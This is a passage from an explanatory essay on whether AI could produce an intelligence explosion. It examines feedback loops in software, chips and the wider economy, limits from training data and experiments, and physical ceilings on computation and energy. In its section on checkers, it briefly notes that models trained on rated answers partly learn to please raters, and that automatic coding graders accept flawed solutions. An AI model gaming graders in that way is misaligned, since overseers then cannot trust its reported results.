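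- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, so that there are more chips.

A software intelligence explosion is driven by the software loop alone. An AI-technology explosion adds improvements in chip technology, and a full-stack explosion adds chip production as well. A shortage of compute threatens a software explosion most, because the other two also increase the supply of compute. If chips and AI labour both increase a thousandfold, research effort does too, whatever the value of σ.

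Building more chip factories would not create an asymptote by itself. If an automated industry could double the number of chips every year, the number would grow exponentially for as long as materials and energy lasted. An asymptote would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, as it does in Solomonoff's model. The chip technology and software loops could in principle shorten it, so the loops are stronger together than separately.

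### A model of the connected loops

Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek combined these effects in a model of the whole economy, with feedback loops through both technology and income. Better chips let people run more AI workers, which can improve software, and better software lets the same chips support more work on chip design. AI workers in ordinary businesses raise output, and people reinvest part of the extra income in research and compute.

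Growth becomes explosive in the model if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This depends on labour's share of income, how fast research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI does in each part of the economy.

In a simplified version, suppose the amount of AI work rises by 1% and AI does a share f of the tasks in software research. Research effort then rises by f%, and software efficiency eventually rises by f × r%, which lets the same chips do that much more AI work. Chip research has the same effect through better chips. In ordinary production, the extra AI work raises output, and part of the income buys equipment that raises output again. If labour receives 60% of income and people save a constant share of output, output eventually rises by f%, and so does the money available for chips. Research on everything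 else also raises output, and reinvestment increases that effect.

Each sector's contribution is the share of its tasks that AI does, multiplied by a weight. The weights below use an r of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy as a whole. The values for chips and the whole economy come from the study of research productivity by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Weight |
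|---|---|
| Software research | 1 |
| Chip research | 5 |
| Production of goods and services | 1 |
| All other research | 0.5 |

If the contributions add up to more than 1, each 1% of additional AI work eventually leads to more than another 1%, and growth has an asymptote. The weights add up to 7.5, so if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 1/7.5, or about 13%. The four economists give the same figure in World Commerce Review for their full calibration.

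Other combinations also reach the threshold. Automating a fifth of chip research would be enough without any AI elsewhere, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. Fully automating software research alone would also bring the total to 1, exactly the threshold, and automating 5% of the tasks everywhere else would raise it to about 1.3. Davidson and colleagues simulated this last combination using their own calibration to trends in AI progress and found a singularity within six years.

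Growth in the model speeds up long before the threshold. The four economists calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The simplified version gives a similar figure and shows why the effect is so large. If the contributions add up to ½, the first 1% of additional AI work leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. If the contributions add up to nearly 1, growth is multiplied many times over. An economy just above the threshold could still take many decades to approach its asymptote, so reaching 13% would not mean that an explosion was imminent.

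### Whether 13% is believable

The low threshold depends on the model setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at exactly 1. At that value, the tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. If AI does 13% of the tasks and the amount of AI work increases a thousandfold, output rises about 2.5-fold when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, output rises by only 15%, and even more AI work would add almost nothing.

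Bottlenecks also weaken the loops as growth proceeds. In the same example, with σ at 0.5, 1% more AI work would raise output by 0.13% at the start but by less than 0.0002% after the thousandfold increase. Contributions that initially added up to 1 would then add up to almost nothing. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important. They reply that AI would also take over new tasks, and that growth could still be explosive if it did so fast enough.

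This reply is sound, but it replaces the 13% threshold with a much stricter condition. If σ is 0.5 and the number of people is fixed, output can reach infinity only if the share of tasks left to people falls to zero by a definite date, as in the research example. A steady fall of 10% a year would not be enough. Without complete automation, growth could still become extremely fast, and even super-exponential if automation accelerated, but it would not reach an asymptote.

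The history of chip design gives another reason to doubt the low threshold. Engineers have used computers for decades to lay out circuits and check them for errors, and every generation of chips has made those computers faster. If such tasks once made up a fifth of chip research, and if tasks combined as they do with a σ of 1, progress in chips should have exploded. Instead, it continued at a fairly steady pace while the number of researchers kept growing. We would expect this pattern if the automated tasks became cheap and the remaining human ones came to account for most of the cost. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because it's hard to say what share of the work the automated tasks represented.

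None of this supports holding compute fixed for years in a forecast. A model needs to include both reinvestment, which is the most obvious response to a shortage, and the bottlenecks that limit what the money can achieve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which sets out Davidson and colleagues' model, is valuable mainly for identifying which links matter most, and its specific threshold deserves less confidence.

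### Quick loops and slow loops

The model's six-year singularity also depends on how soon gains in one part of the economy become inputs to another. The software loop can use existing chips, and existing factories can make new chip designs. Producing more chips requires new factories, specialised machines to equip them and power stations to run the finished chips, all of which take years to build. Reinvested income mostly faces the same delay, because money cannot buy more chips than the industry can make.

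Chip research is therefore the strongest loop, providing five of the 7.5 points in the simplified version, but its results arrive only after manufacture. Software research is the quickest loop but provides only one point. That puts it right at the threshold when AI does all of it, and a shortage of compute for experiments could easily push it below. If σ is below 1, there will probably be a burst of software progress that slows as experiments become scarce, followed by a longer acceleration limited by how fast people, and later robots, can build factories.

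## Limits of training data and real-world experiment

AI capability could level off for lack of information even if chips were unlimited, because calculation can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded and that doesn't follow from known facts.

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula that shows how this could happen to a language model, which learns by predicting the next token in a text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. If N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on, then

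loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 represents the part of the text that no model could predict. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term as the data grows. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of about 1.85.

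### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text that people have made public. If trends continued, training sets would be as large as the entire stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. The date would be slightly earlier if companies "overtrained" their models, which means training a smaller model on more text than is efficient for its size so that it is cheaper to run. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites 2028 as the likely date, or 2026 with heavy overtraining.

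Companies now overtrain their models, by up to 100 times the efficient level for the leading ones, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* reports that these leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

But progress in pretraining does not seem to have stopped. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. This is evidence against an immediate data wall, but it comes from one company and covers only code, which AI can produce and test. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares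 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small, and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

Companies have also learned to get more out of the text they have. Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on different combinations of the public methods and data sets released each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 data set contained only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were searching the whole web and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

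Filtering can't keep improving forever, because each stricter filter leaves less text. A company that filters very strictly has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger, less carefully chosen set. Large models may also benefit less from filtering than the small ones in this experiment. Patel and Han conclude that pretraining progress would stall if AI-written text could not extend the supply, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

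### Making new data with a checker

A model can write unlimited text, but unfiltered output adds no facts about the world that the model did not already have. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* also objects that such text is less varied than human writing, and that nobody can verify its quality in open-ended subjects. In mathematics and programming, a checker can provide some of the missing information by separating right answers from wrong ones. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

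1. A model produces a large number of problems and attempted solutions.
2. A program checks the solutions, which is usually much easier than finding them.
3. The company throws away the failures and trains a model on the rest.
4. The improved model can solve some problems that were previously too hard, and the process repeats.

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a version of the same process, in which companies spend computing power to find good answers and then train the model to produce them. The model has to succeed occasionally from the start, or it has no good answers to learn from. This is one reason companies still pay human experts to write worked examples.

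The checker also has to be very accurate when problems are hard. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts and 100 of them are right. The table shows what happens if the checker accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones.

| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
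| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 10% | 9,990 | 1% |

A program that checks formal proofs belongs near the top of this table. Software tests are less reliable. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. For an essay or a business plan, the only test may be somebody's opinion, and a model that trains on the highest-rated answers partly learns to please the person rating them.

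Simulated environments avoid this problem when designers know the rules of what they are simulating. AlphaGo Zero could learn Go by playing against itself because the rules determine which moves win, and computation can gradually find those moves. There is no comparable set of rules for running a company or negotiating a treaty.

Building the environments also takes human labor. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, which makes them, of one engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Patel expects AI to remove this bottleneck. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more environments than exist today. More environments would help most with skills that are easy to test. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends on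 scarce human experts and that anyone who scales it up too quickly will "just produce slop".

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks expert data has mattered less than this suggests. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he argues that training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have a better idea of what to build and use AI to build it. He guesses that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, replied that oil accounts for only about 1.5% of the world economy, yet the economy would stop without it. Both could be right, since a small amount of expert data may be essential even if doubling it would add little.

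### Learning from less data

If AI systems learned as efficiently as people, they would need far fewer examples. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, at least 50,000 times fewer than a leading model's training set contains. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if we count the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world, Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data.

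Patel thinks evolution found a good learning method but left most of the learning to the brain, within a lifetime. He argues that the human genome has no room for the equivalent of a trained model, because it is only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. If he is right, people are evidence that much more efficient learning is possible.

Larger models of the current kind would not close the gap. In the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model needs roughly a tenth as much data as a model of the most efficient size to reach the same loss. A better learning method would have to close the rest of the gap. According to Transformer, Davidson expects AI researchers to find one fairly quickly. He argues that a system able to teach itself law, games and drug discovery would probably have learned how to learn, and might need only a little human data to confirm that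 its method works in other fields.

Reed thinks most past gains came from better data, which is consistent with Patel and Han's experiment, so there is little record of the improvement Davidson expects. He also argues that for most tasks, the relevant data doesn't exist. Without examples, even a learner that is a thousand times more efficient learns nothing. The internet contains the code of millions of programs, but for winning elections or raising money it has mostly descriptions and advice. Claude, for example, writes convincingly about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

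Greenblatt replies that AI could learn such tasks on the job. He estimates that the best models can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person would after a few weeks, while models from a few generations earlier could only match what a person would learn in about a day. He expects training in many varied environments to produce a general ability to learn unfamiliar work. This is plausible, but a codebase is already written down. Someone new to a chip factory also has to discover things that nobody has written down, some of which only become clear when a batch of chips fails.

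### Waiting for the world

Real-world feedback can be hard to interpret as well as slow. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to build training data sets, points out that even when we can see a person handled a task well, we often can't tell how the alternatives would have turned out. Reed adds that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company can't calculate what customers will want from a new product if the customers don't know until they see it.

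Science has the same difficulty. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* discusses how long astronomers took to work out the shape of the solar system. Confirming a correct idea can take decades or longer, and in the meantime the better theory may make worse predictions. Copernicus's theory did, because it gave the planets circular orbits around the Sun, and a checker that scored theories only by their current accuracy would have rejected it.

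More intelligence can reduce the number of experiments but cannot always shorten them. Suppose improving a manufacturing process takes 20 experiments of three months each, and each one depends on the result of the last. The work takes five years, however many AI systems plan it. If better judgement reduces the number of experiments to four, it takes one year. Testing a thousand variants at once helps only if the planners can list the useful variants in advance. As long as one experiment is necessary, the work takes at least three months.

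Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks that AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. His estimate is a guess, but the delays would add up, because each attempt has to finish before anyone can learn from it.

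### Whether AI research can be checked

The slow subjects would matter less to an intelligence explosion if AI research gave quick and clear feedback. Patel became convinced during 2026 that it does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had argued that training AI on one checkable skill after another made little sense if it would soon be able to learn as people do. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

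He argues that trying huge numbers of ideas and keeping the successful ones is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and AI is still poor at inventing new theories, whereas AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Greenblatt adds that AI researchers can see partial progress. Someone trying to make training twice as fast knows when they are halfway there, while a mathematician with an unfinished proof may not know how close it is to completion.

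The researcher Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argued that good methods tend to work on many kinds of problems. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images.

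OpenAI's figures give Wu's objection some support. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of the company's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved enormously over that time, but the gains came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. An automated laboratory that judged its work only by this loss would have missed them. Patel's other measures might have detected them, but researchers would still have had to decide which measures to trust.

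The more serious difficulty is that some results appear only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new model design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that tested only small models might discard the design. Greenblatt considers decisions about large experiments the hardest part of AI research to check, because a company gets only a few attempts. If a full-scale run takes three months and occupies the whole cluster, the company gets four results a year.

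Greenblatt suggests several ways to reduce this dependence. AI could get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, and it could practise finding bugs that researchers have planted in training code. Companies can also train smaller models so that they can learn from more runs, and he thinks they already do. He believes researchers could have got interesting results from reasoning training on GPT-3, years before reasoning models arrived, if they had handled the details well enough. A large model may not have been necessary in that case.

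Results that depend on scale also affect estimates of the returns to research, r. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 calculations, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests both sets of methods at the smaller scale of 2025, the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient. That is about 24% less progress on a logarithmic scale, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

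Davidson thinks the real effect is small, because companies probably compare methods every few months, before their training runs have grown much. That may be true of the companies' private figures, but most published estimates of r use records that cover several years, so their errors could be larger.

Patel is therefore probably right that AI research is checkable enough for AI to become very good at much of it. But checking results isn't always quick, and AI that is excellent at small experiments could still have to wait for large ones to finish.

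### Ceiling or speed limit

The limited stock of human text does not appear to cap AI capability in mathematics or programming, where computers can generate new problems and check the answers. In most other fields, such as medicine, manufacturing and business, people and machines can keep gathering data, so capability can keep rising, but only as fast as experiments and experience allow. Lack of data sets a permanent limit only where nobody can ever obtain the information, for example because an event happened once and left no record.

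A vertical asymptote is impossible if every round of improvement includes an experiment with a minimum length, because Ord's theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* requires the time for each round to shrink towards zero. This limit might not apply to a measure that covered only mathematics, but it would apply to a measure of general ability that depended on slower fields. AI research lies between mathematics and those slower fields. If small training runs predicted the results of large ones so reliably that the large ones were unnecessary, AI research would be more like mathematics. Otherwise, the length of a large training run would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

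## Physical limits on computation and energy

Training runs also need chips and electricity, and physics limits how much computing either can supply. Today's computing power or efficiency would have to double about seven times to reach the nearest of these limits and more than a hundred times to reach the farthest.

### Chips and electricity in 2026

Manufacturers make an AI chip by joining processor circuits to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of these chips and that demand still exceeds supply. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was short of both its most advanced circuits and its packaging in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's chief executive had already described the packaging shortage in July, according to *TSMC's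 CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

Packaging and memory are harder for AI chip designers to get than circuits. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's supply of packaging and memory for AI chips in 2025, but about 12% of its most advanced circuits. They can get more circuits by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but more packaging requires new production lines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that TSMC can package over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027. Packaging machines now take up to eight months to arrive.

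The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The largest AI data centre by power in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the spring of 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then will have 2,263 megawatts. This may be an early sign of a slowdown, although Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun, and companies could still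 start others.

AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI. Brookings reports that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, which implies average world use of about 3,200 gigawatts. If AI now uses 30 gigawatts, its use would have to double a little under seven times to consume all the electricity the world generates. In one scenario described by Our World in Data, AI uses only about 1.5% of world electricity in 2030, which would be about one doubling from the 30-gigawatt level.

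### The efficiency limit of present transistors

More efficient chips would do more computing with the same electricity. Today's chips use a technology called CMOS, which represents bits as electric charge and processes them with tiny switches, the transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient this technology can become. They assumed that each transistor that switches also charges at least one wire, so that

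energy per operation = N × (Q + CLV²)

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the energy each switch uses, C the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt), L the average wire length and V the voltage.

They then chose a plausible range for each quantity in the best possible chip. A simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and about 30 of them switch in a typical operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so they set N's range at 30 to 3,000. The voltage, about 0.7 volts today, could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6.

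Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, or 7.7 doublings. The range within one standard deviation is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, or between five and ten doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a historical pace of one doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, 7.7 doublings would take about 21 years. Chips newer than the H100 have already achieved part of this gain.

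The comparison depends on how we convert between levels of precision. The H100's figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, and Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because a simple multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. Real chips gain less from lower precision. The H100's rated speed is 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, which is double the speed rather than the quadruple implied by the square rule. If a 4-bit operation uses a quarter as much energy as a 16-bit one, the remaining gap is about two doublings larger.

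This ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips were free, the total cost would fall elevenfold. If they were also 207 times as efficient, it would fall about 2,300-fold, which is about 11 doublings of computation per dollar. Any further fall would require cheaper electricity.

### Landauer's bound

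Other technologies might surpass the CMOS limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^−21 because they leave out the factor ln 2, but the difference is small compared with their other uncertainties.

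Landauer's bound applies to erased bits, but AI chip performance is measured in arithmetic operations. If a 4-bit operation switches 300 transistors, the middle of Ho and colleagues' range on a logarithmic scale, and every switch erases one bit, then an operation needs at least 8.6 × 10^−19 joules. One joule therefore allows at most 1.2 × 10^18 operations, about 51,000 times as many as the H100 performs per joule, or 16 doublings. With 3,000 switches per operation the gap is 12 doublings, and with 30 it is 19.

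Even then, reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get past the bound by using less energy per operation. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require a very different kind of chip.

Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's bound to calculate the maximum rate of computing that a power supply allows. At room temperature, 1,037 megawatts could support at most 3.6 × 10^29 bit erasures a second. Better software could not raise this limit for a conventional computer.

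### Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute, whether or not it erases anything. In 1962 Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, calculated that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where mc² is the energy equivalent of the mass and h is Planck's constant. For a kilogram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second.

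In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a limit exactly four times Bremermann's. A system with energy E takes at least h/4E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, so a kilogram can perform at most 4mc²/h, or about 5.4 × 10^50, operations a second. To reach this limit, a computer would have to devote its entire mass-energy to computing. If it occupied one litre, its temperature would be hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build anything like it.

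If an H100 weighs a kilogram and each 4-bit operation counts as 300 bit operations, the chip performs about 5 × 10^18 bit operations a second. Bremermann's limit is then roughly 104 doublings above that rate, and Lloyd's is roughly 106. A tenfold error in either assumption would change these figures by only three or four doublings.

### The Sun and the speed of light

The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in total. Starting from 30 gigawatts, power use would have to double about 22 times to reach the first figure and 54 times to reach the second. Nobody could use all of the Sun's output on Earth, because the waste heat would melt the planet. A computer that radiated that much heat at room temperature would need the surface area of a sphere somewhat wider than the orbit of Mars.

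| Ceiling | Today | At the ceiling | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the world's present electricity | 30 GW | 3,200 GW | 7 |
| CMOS efficiency | 2.3 × 10^13 operations per joule | 4.7 × 10^15 | 8 |
| Landauer's bound | 2.3 × 10^13 operations per joule | 1.2 × 10^18 | 16 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 30 GW | 1.7 × 10^8 GW | 22 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30 GW | 3.8 × 10^17 GW | 54 |
| Bremermann's limit, per kilogram | 5 × 10^18 bit operations a second | 1.4 × 10^50 | 104 |
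| Lloyd's limit, per kilogram | 5 × 10^18 bit operations a second | 5.4 × 10^50 | 106 |

Total operations per second equal the power supply multiplied by operations per joule, so we can add doublings of power to doublings of efficiency. Running the best CMOS chips on all of the world's present electricity would take about 14 doublings, a 22,000-fold increase. Running them on the Sun's entire output would take about 61. The last two rows of the table count operations per kilogram of hardware, so we can't add them to the others.

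Growing beyond the Sun means travelling to other stars, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such growth would be slow and cubic. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years an expanding civilisation can have reached at most a sphere t light years in radius, whose volume grows as t³. About a dozen stars lie within ten light years, so the first decade would bring three or four doublings at most. Each later doubling takes longer, because doubling the volume requires increasing the radius by 26%. After 10,000 years of expansion, the next doubling would take another 2,600. Reaching all 200 billion stars in our galaxy would take about 38 doublings and tens of thousands of years.

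Lloyd's limit and the light-speed bound together rule out a vertical asymptote in computing power under known physics. At any date, only a finite amount of matter and energy is within reach, and each kilogram can perform only a finite number of operations per second.

### How a ceiling turns a hyperbola into an S-curve

A ceiling changes the feedback law itself. Ord models it by subtracting a damping term that is negligible at first and later grows until it cancels the feedback. If capability A follows the power law with p = 2 and its ceiling is K, a simple version is

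dA/dt = kA² − kA³/K = kA²(1 − A/K)

The factor in brackets is the share of the possible improvement that remains. When A is a hundredth of K, it reduces growth by only 1%. Growth is fastest when A reaches two-thirds of K, then slows, and stops at K. The curve is a lopsided S, with a long, slow start and an abrupt end.

We can find its timing by adding up dA/(kA²(1 − A/K)), the time that each small gain takes. Starting from A = 1, the time to reach level A is given by

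kt = 1 − 1/A + (1/K) × log[A(K − 1)/(K − A)]

Without the last term, this is the ordinary hyperbola, whose asymptote is at t = 1/k. The last term is the delay caused by the ceiling. It grows without limit as A approaches K, so the curve never reaches K. In the following table, k is 0.1, so the asymptote would be at year ten if there were no ceiling.

| Ceiling K | Level at the end of year 10 | Further time to reach 99% of K |
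|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 184 | 38 days |
| 1 million | 87,000 | 92 minutes |
| 1 billion | 56 million | 8 seconds |

In every row, capability remains finite past the date when the hyperbola would have become infinite. Raising the ceiling makes the rise in capability larger and more sudden. With a ceiling 61 doublings above the starting level, growth would stay within 1% of the hyperbola's speed for the first 54 doublings. The ceiling would rule out infinite capability but would hardly affect anything else that people might worry about.

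### Limits on speed

The last rows of that table are also unrealistic because the doublings become too fast. In the undamped hyperbola, the 59th doubling takes about half a nanosecond, which is one clock cycle of an H100. Light travels 16 centimetres in that time. No process that has to build or train anything could double that fast, so limits on speed would slow growth long before the curve neared such a high ceiling.

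According to Ord, if a limit on speed lets A gain at most a fixed number of units a year, its curve eventually becomes a straight diagonal line, and if the limit is a fixed percentage a year, the curve eventually becomes exponential. A minimum generation time can have either effect, depending on what each generation adds. In both cases A still grows without bound, and only a ceiling on its level makes it flatten.

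Most of the constraints in 2026 limit how fast AI computing power can grow. The packaging shortage restricts how many chips TSMC can deliver this year, but the company plans to double its capacity next year. Slow construction of power stations and transmission lines delays data centres but doesn't limit their eventual size. If the world's AI computing power kept doubling every nine months, it would take about 11 years to complete the 14 doublings needed to match the best CMOS chips running on all of today's electricity.

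Size also limits speed. In a computer large enough to use the Sun's whole output at room temperature, a signal would take almost half an hour to cross the machine. Such a computer could work on an enormous number of problems in parallel, but it would take a long time to solve any problem that required all the machine's parts to exchange data repeatedly.

### How far software can go on fixed hardware

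Software improvements on existing chips are limited too, because a program needs at least one operation to do a job. If a model performs a trillion operations to write each token, no improvement can make it more than a trillion times as efficient at writing tokens of the same quality. That is about 40 doublings, and the limit must be far lower, since no program could write a competent research paper with one operation per token.

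In models of software efficiency, the returns to research, r, therefore can't stay above 1 forever, but they can for a while. Even ten doublings of efficiency would let the same chips do the work of a thousand times as many AI researchers.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of an H100's power, which gives some idea of how much more efficient computers could become. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. One H100 performs about that many. Epoch AI estimates that the chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. On Carlsmith's estimate, they could support about as many minds of human ability.

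Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, and the right software may be extremely hard to find. The brain shows only that human ability is possible at low power, which is little evidence of how much further software could go. According to Ord, even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game to an opponent with a large enough advantage, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

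### Whether the limits come early or late

Thorstad has argued that ordinary constraints, such as the need for mines, factories and power supplies, will limit growth in AI, and the figures for chips and electricity support him. AI is unlikely ever to get all of the world's electricity. If it gets a tenth and chips stay with CMOS, total computing power can double only about 11 more times. Those doublings would probably be slow, because the historical pace of efficiency gains alone implies about two decades.

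If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, eleven doublings would also achieve less than they seem to, since they amount to just over three tenfold increases. GPT-4 took roughly ten thousand times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, or four tenfold increases. On this view, the hardware within reach allows a little less progress than took place between those two models.

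Proponents can accept this arithmetic and still expect AI far beyond human ability. The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was very large, and a similar gain in systems that already do research could take them well past the best people. Better software would add to that gain without new chips. The supply of electricity could also grow, since the sunlight reaching the Earth delivers about 50,000 times as much power as the world now uses as electricity. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, even the sceptics' 11 doublings would be enough for the thousandfold increase that Loosemore and Goertzel argued for.

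The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much ability each doubling of computing power adds. The physical limits are the same on either view, and they leave room for a very large rise in computing power. The sceptics have the better evidence on speed, because the most foreseeable doublings depend on chip factories and power stations that take years to build. A sudden explosion would have to come mostly from software, whose limits we have the least evidence about.

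## How the choice of measure creates or removes an asymptote

How much ability each doubling of computing power adds depends partly on how we measure ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes two difficulties. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. Chollet, for example, thinks it is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, not the number of skills a system has. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not determine their scores. Three systems could score 1, 2 and 3, or 10, 100 and 1,000. If they came out a year apart, progress would be linear with the first set of scores and exponential with the second.

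### Chess ratings and playing strength

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion in a series of posts for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Chess players measure skill by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. Felten showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic performance had both grown exponentially. He concluded that exponential improvements in the inputs had produced only linear progress.

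Felten suggested that designing machines might have the same diminishing returns. If a machine's intelligence, I, rises at a speed proportional to log I, then over a long time T it grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He found it very plausible that machine design works this way, based on his knowledge of computational complexity theory, but he did not claim to know it. He thought that people who predict an explosion should have to show otherwise.

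According to Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Ord makes the same point. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and a player with twice an opponent's strength has two-to-one odds of winning. An extra 100 points multiplies strength by about 1.8, and an extra 400 by ten. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential.

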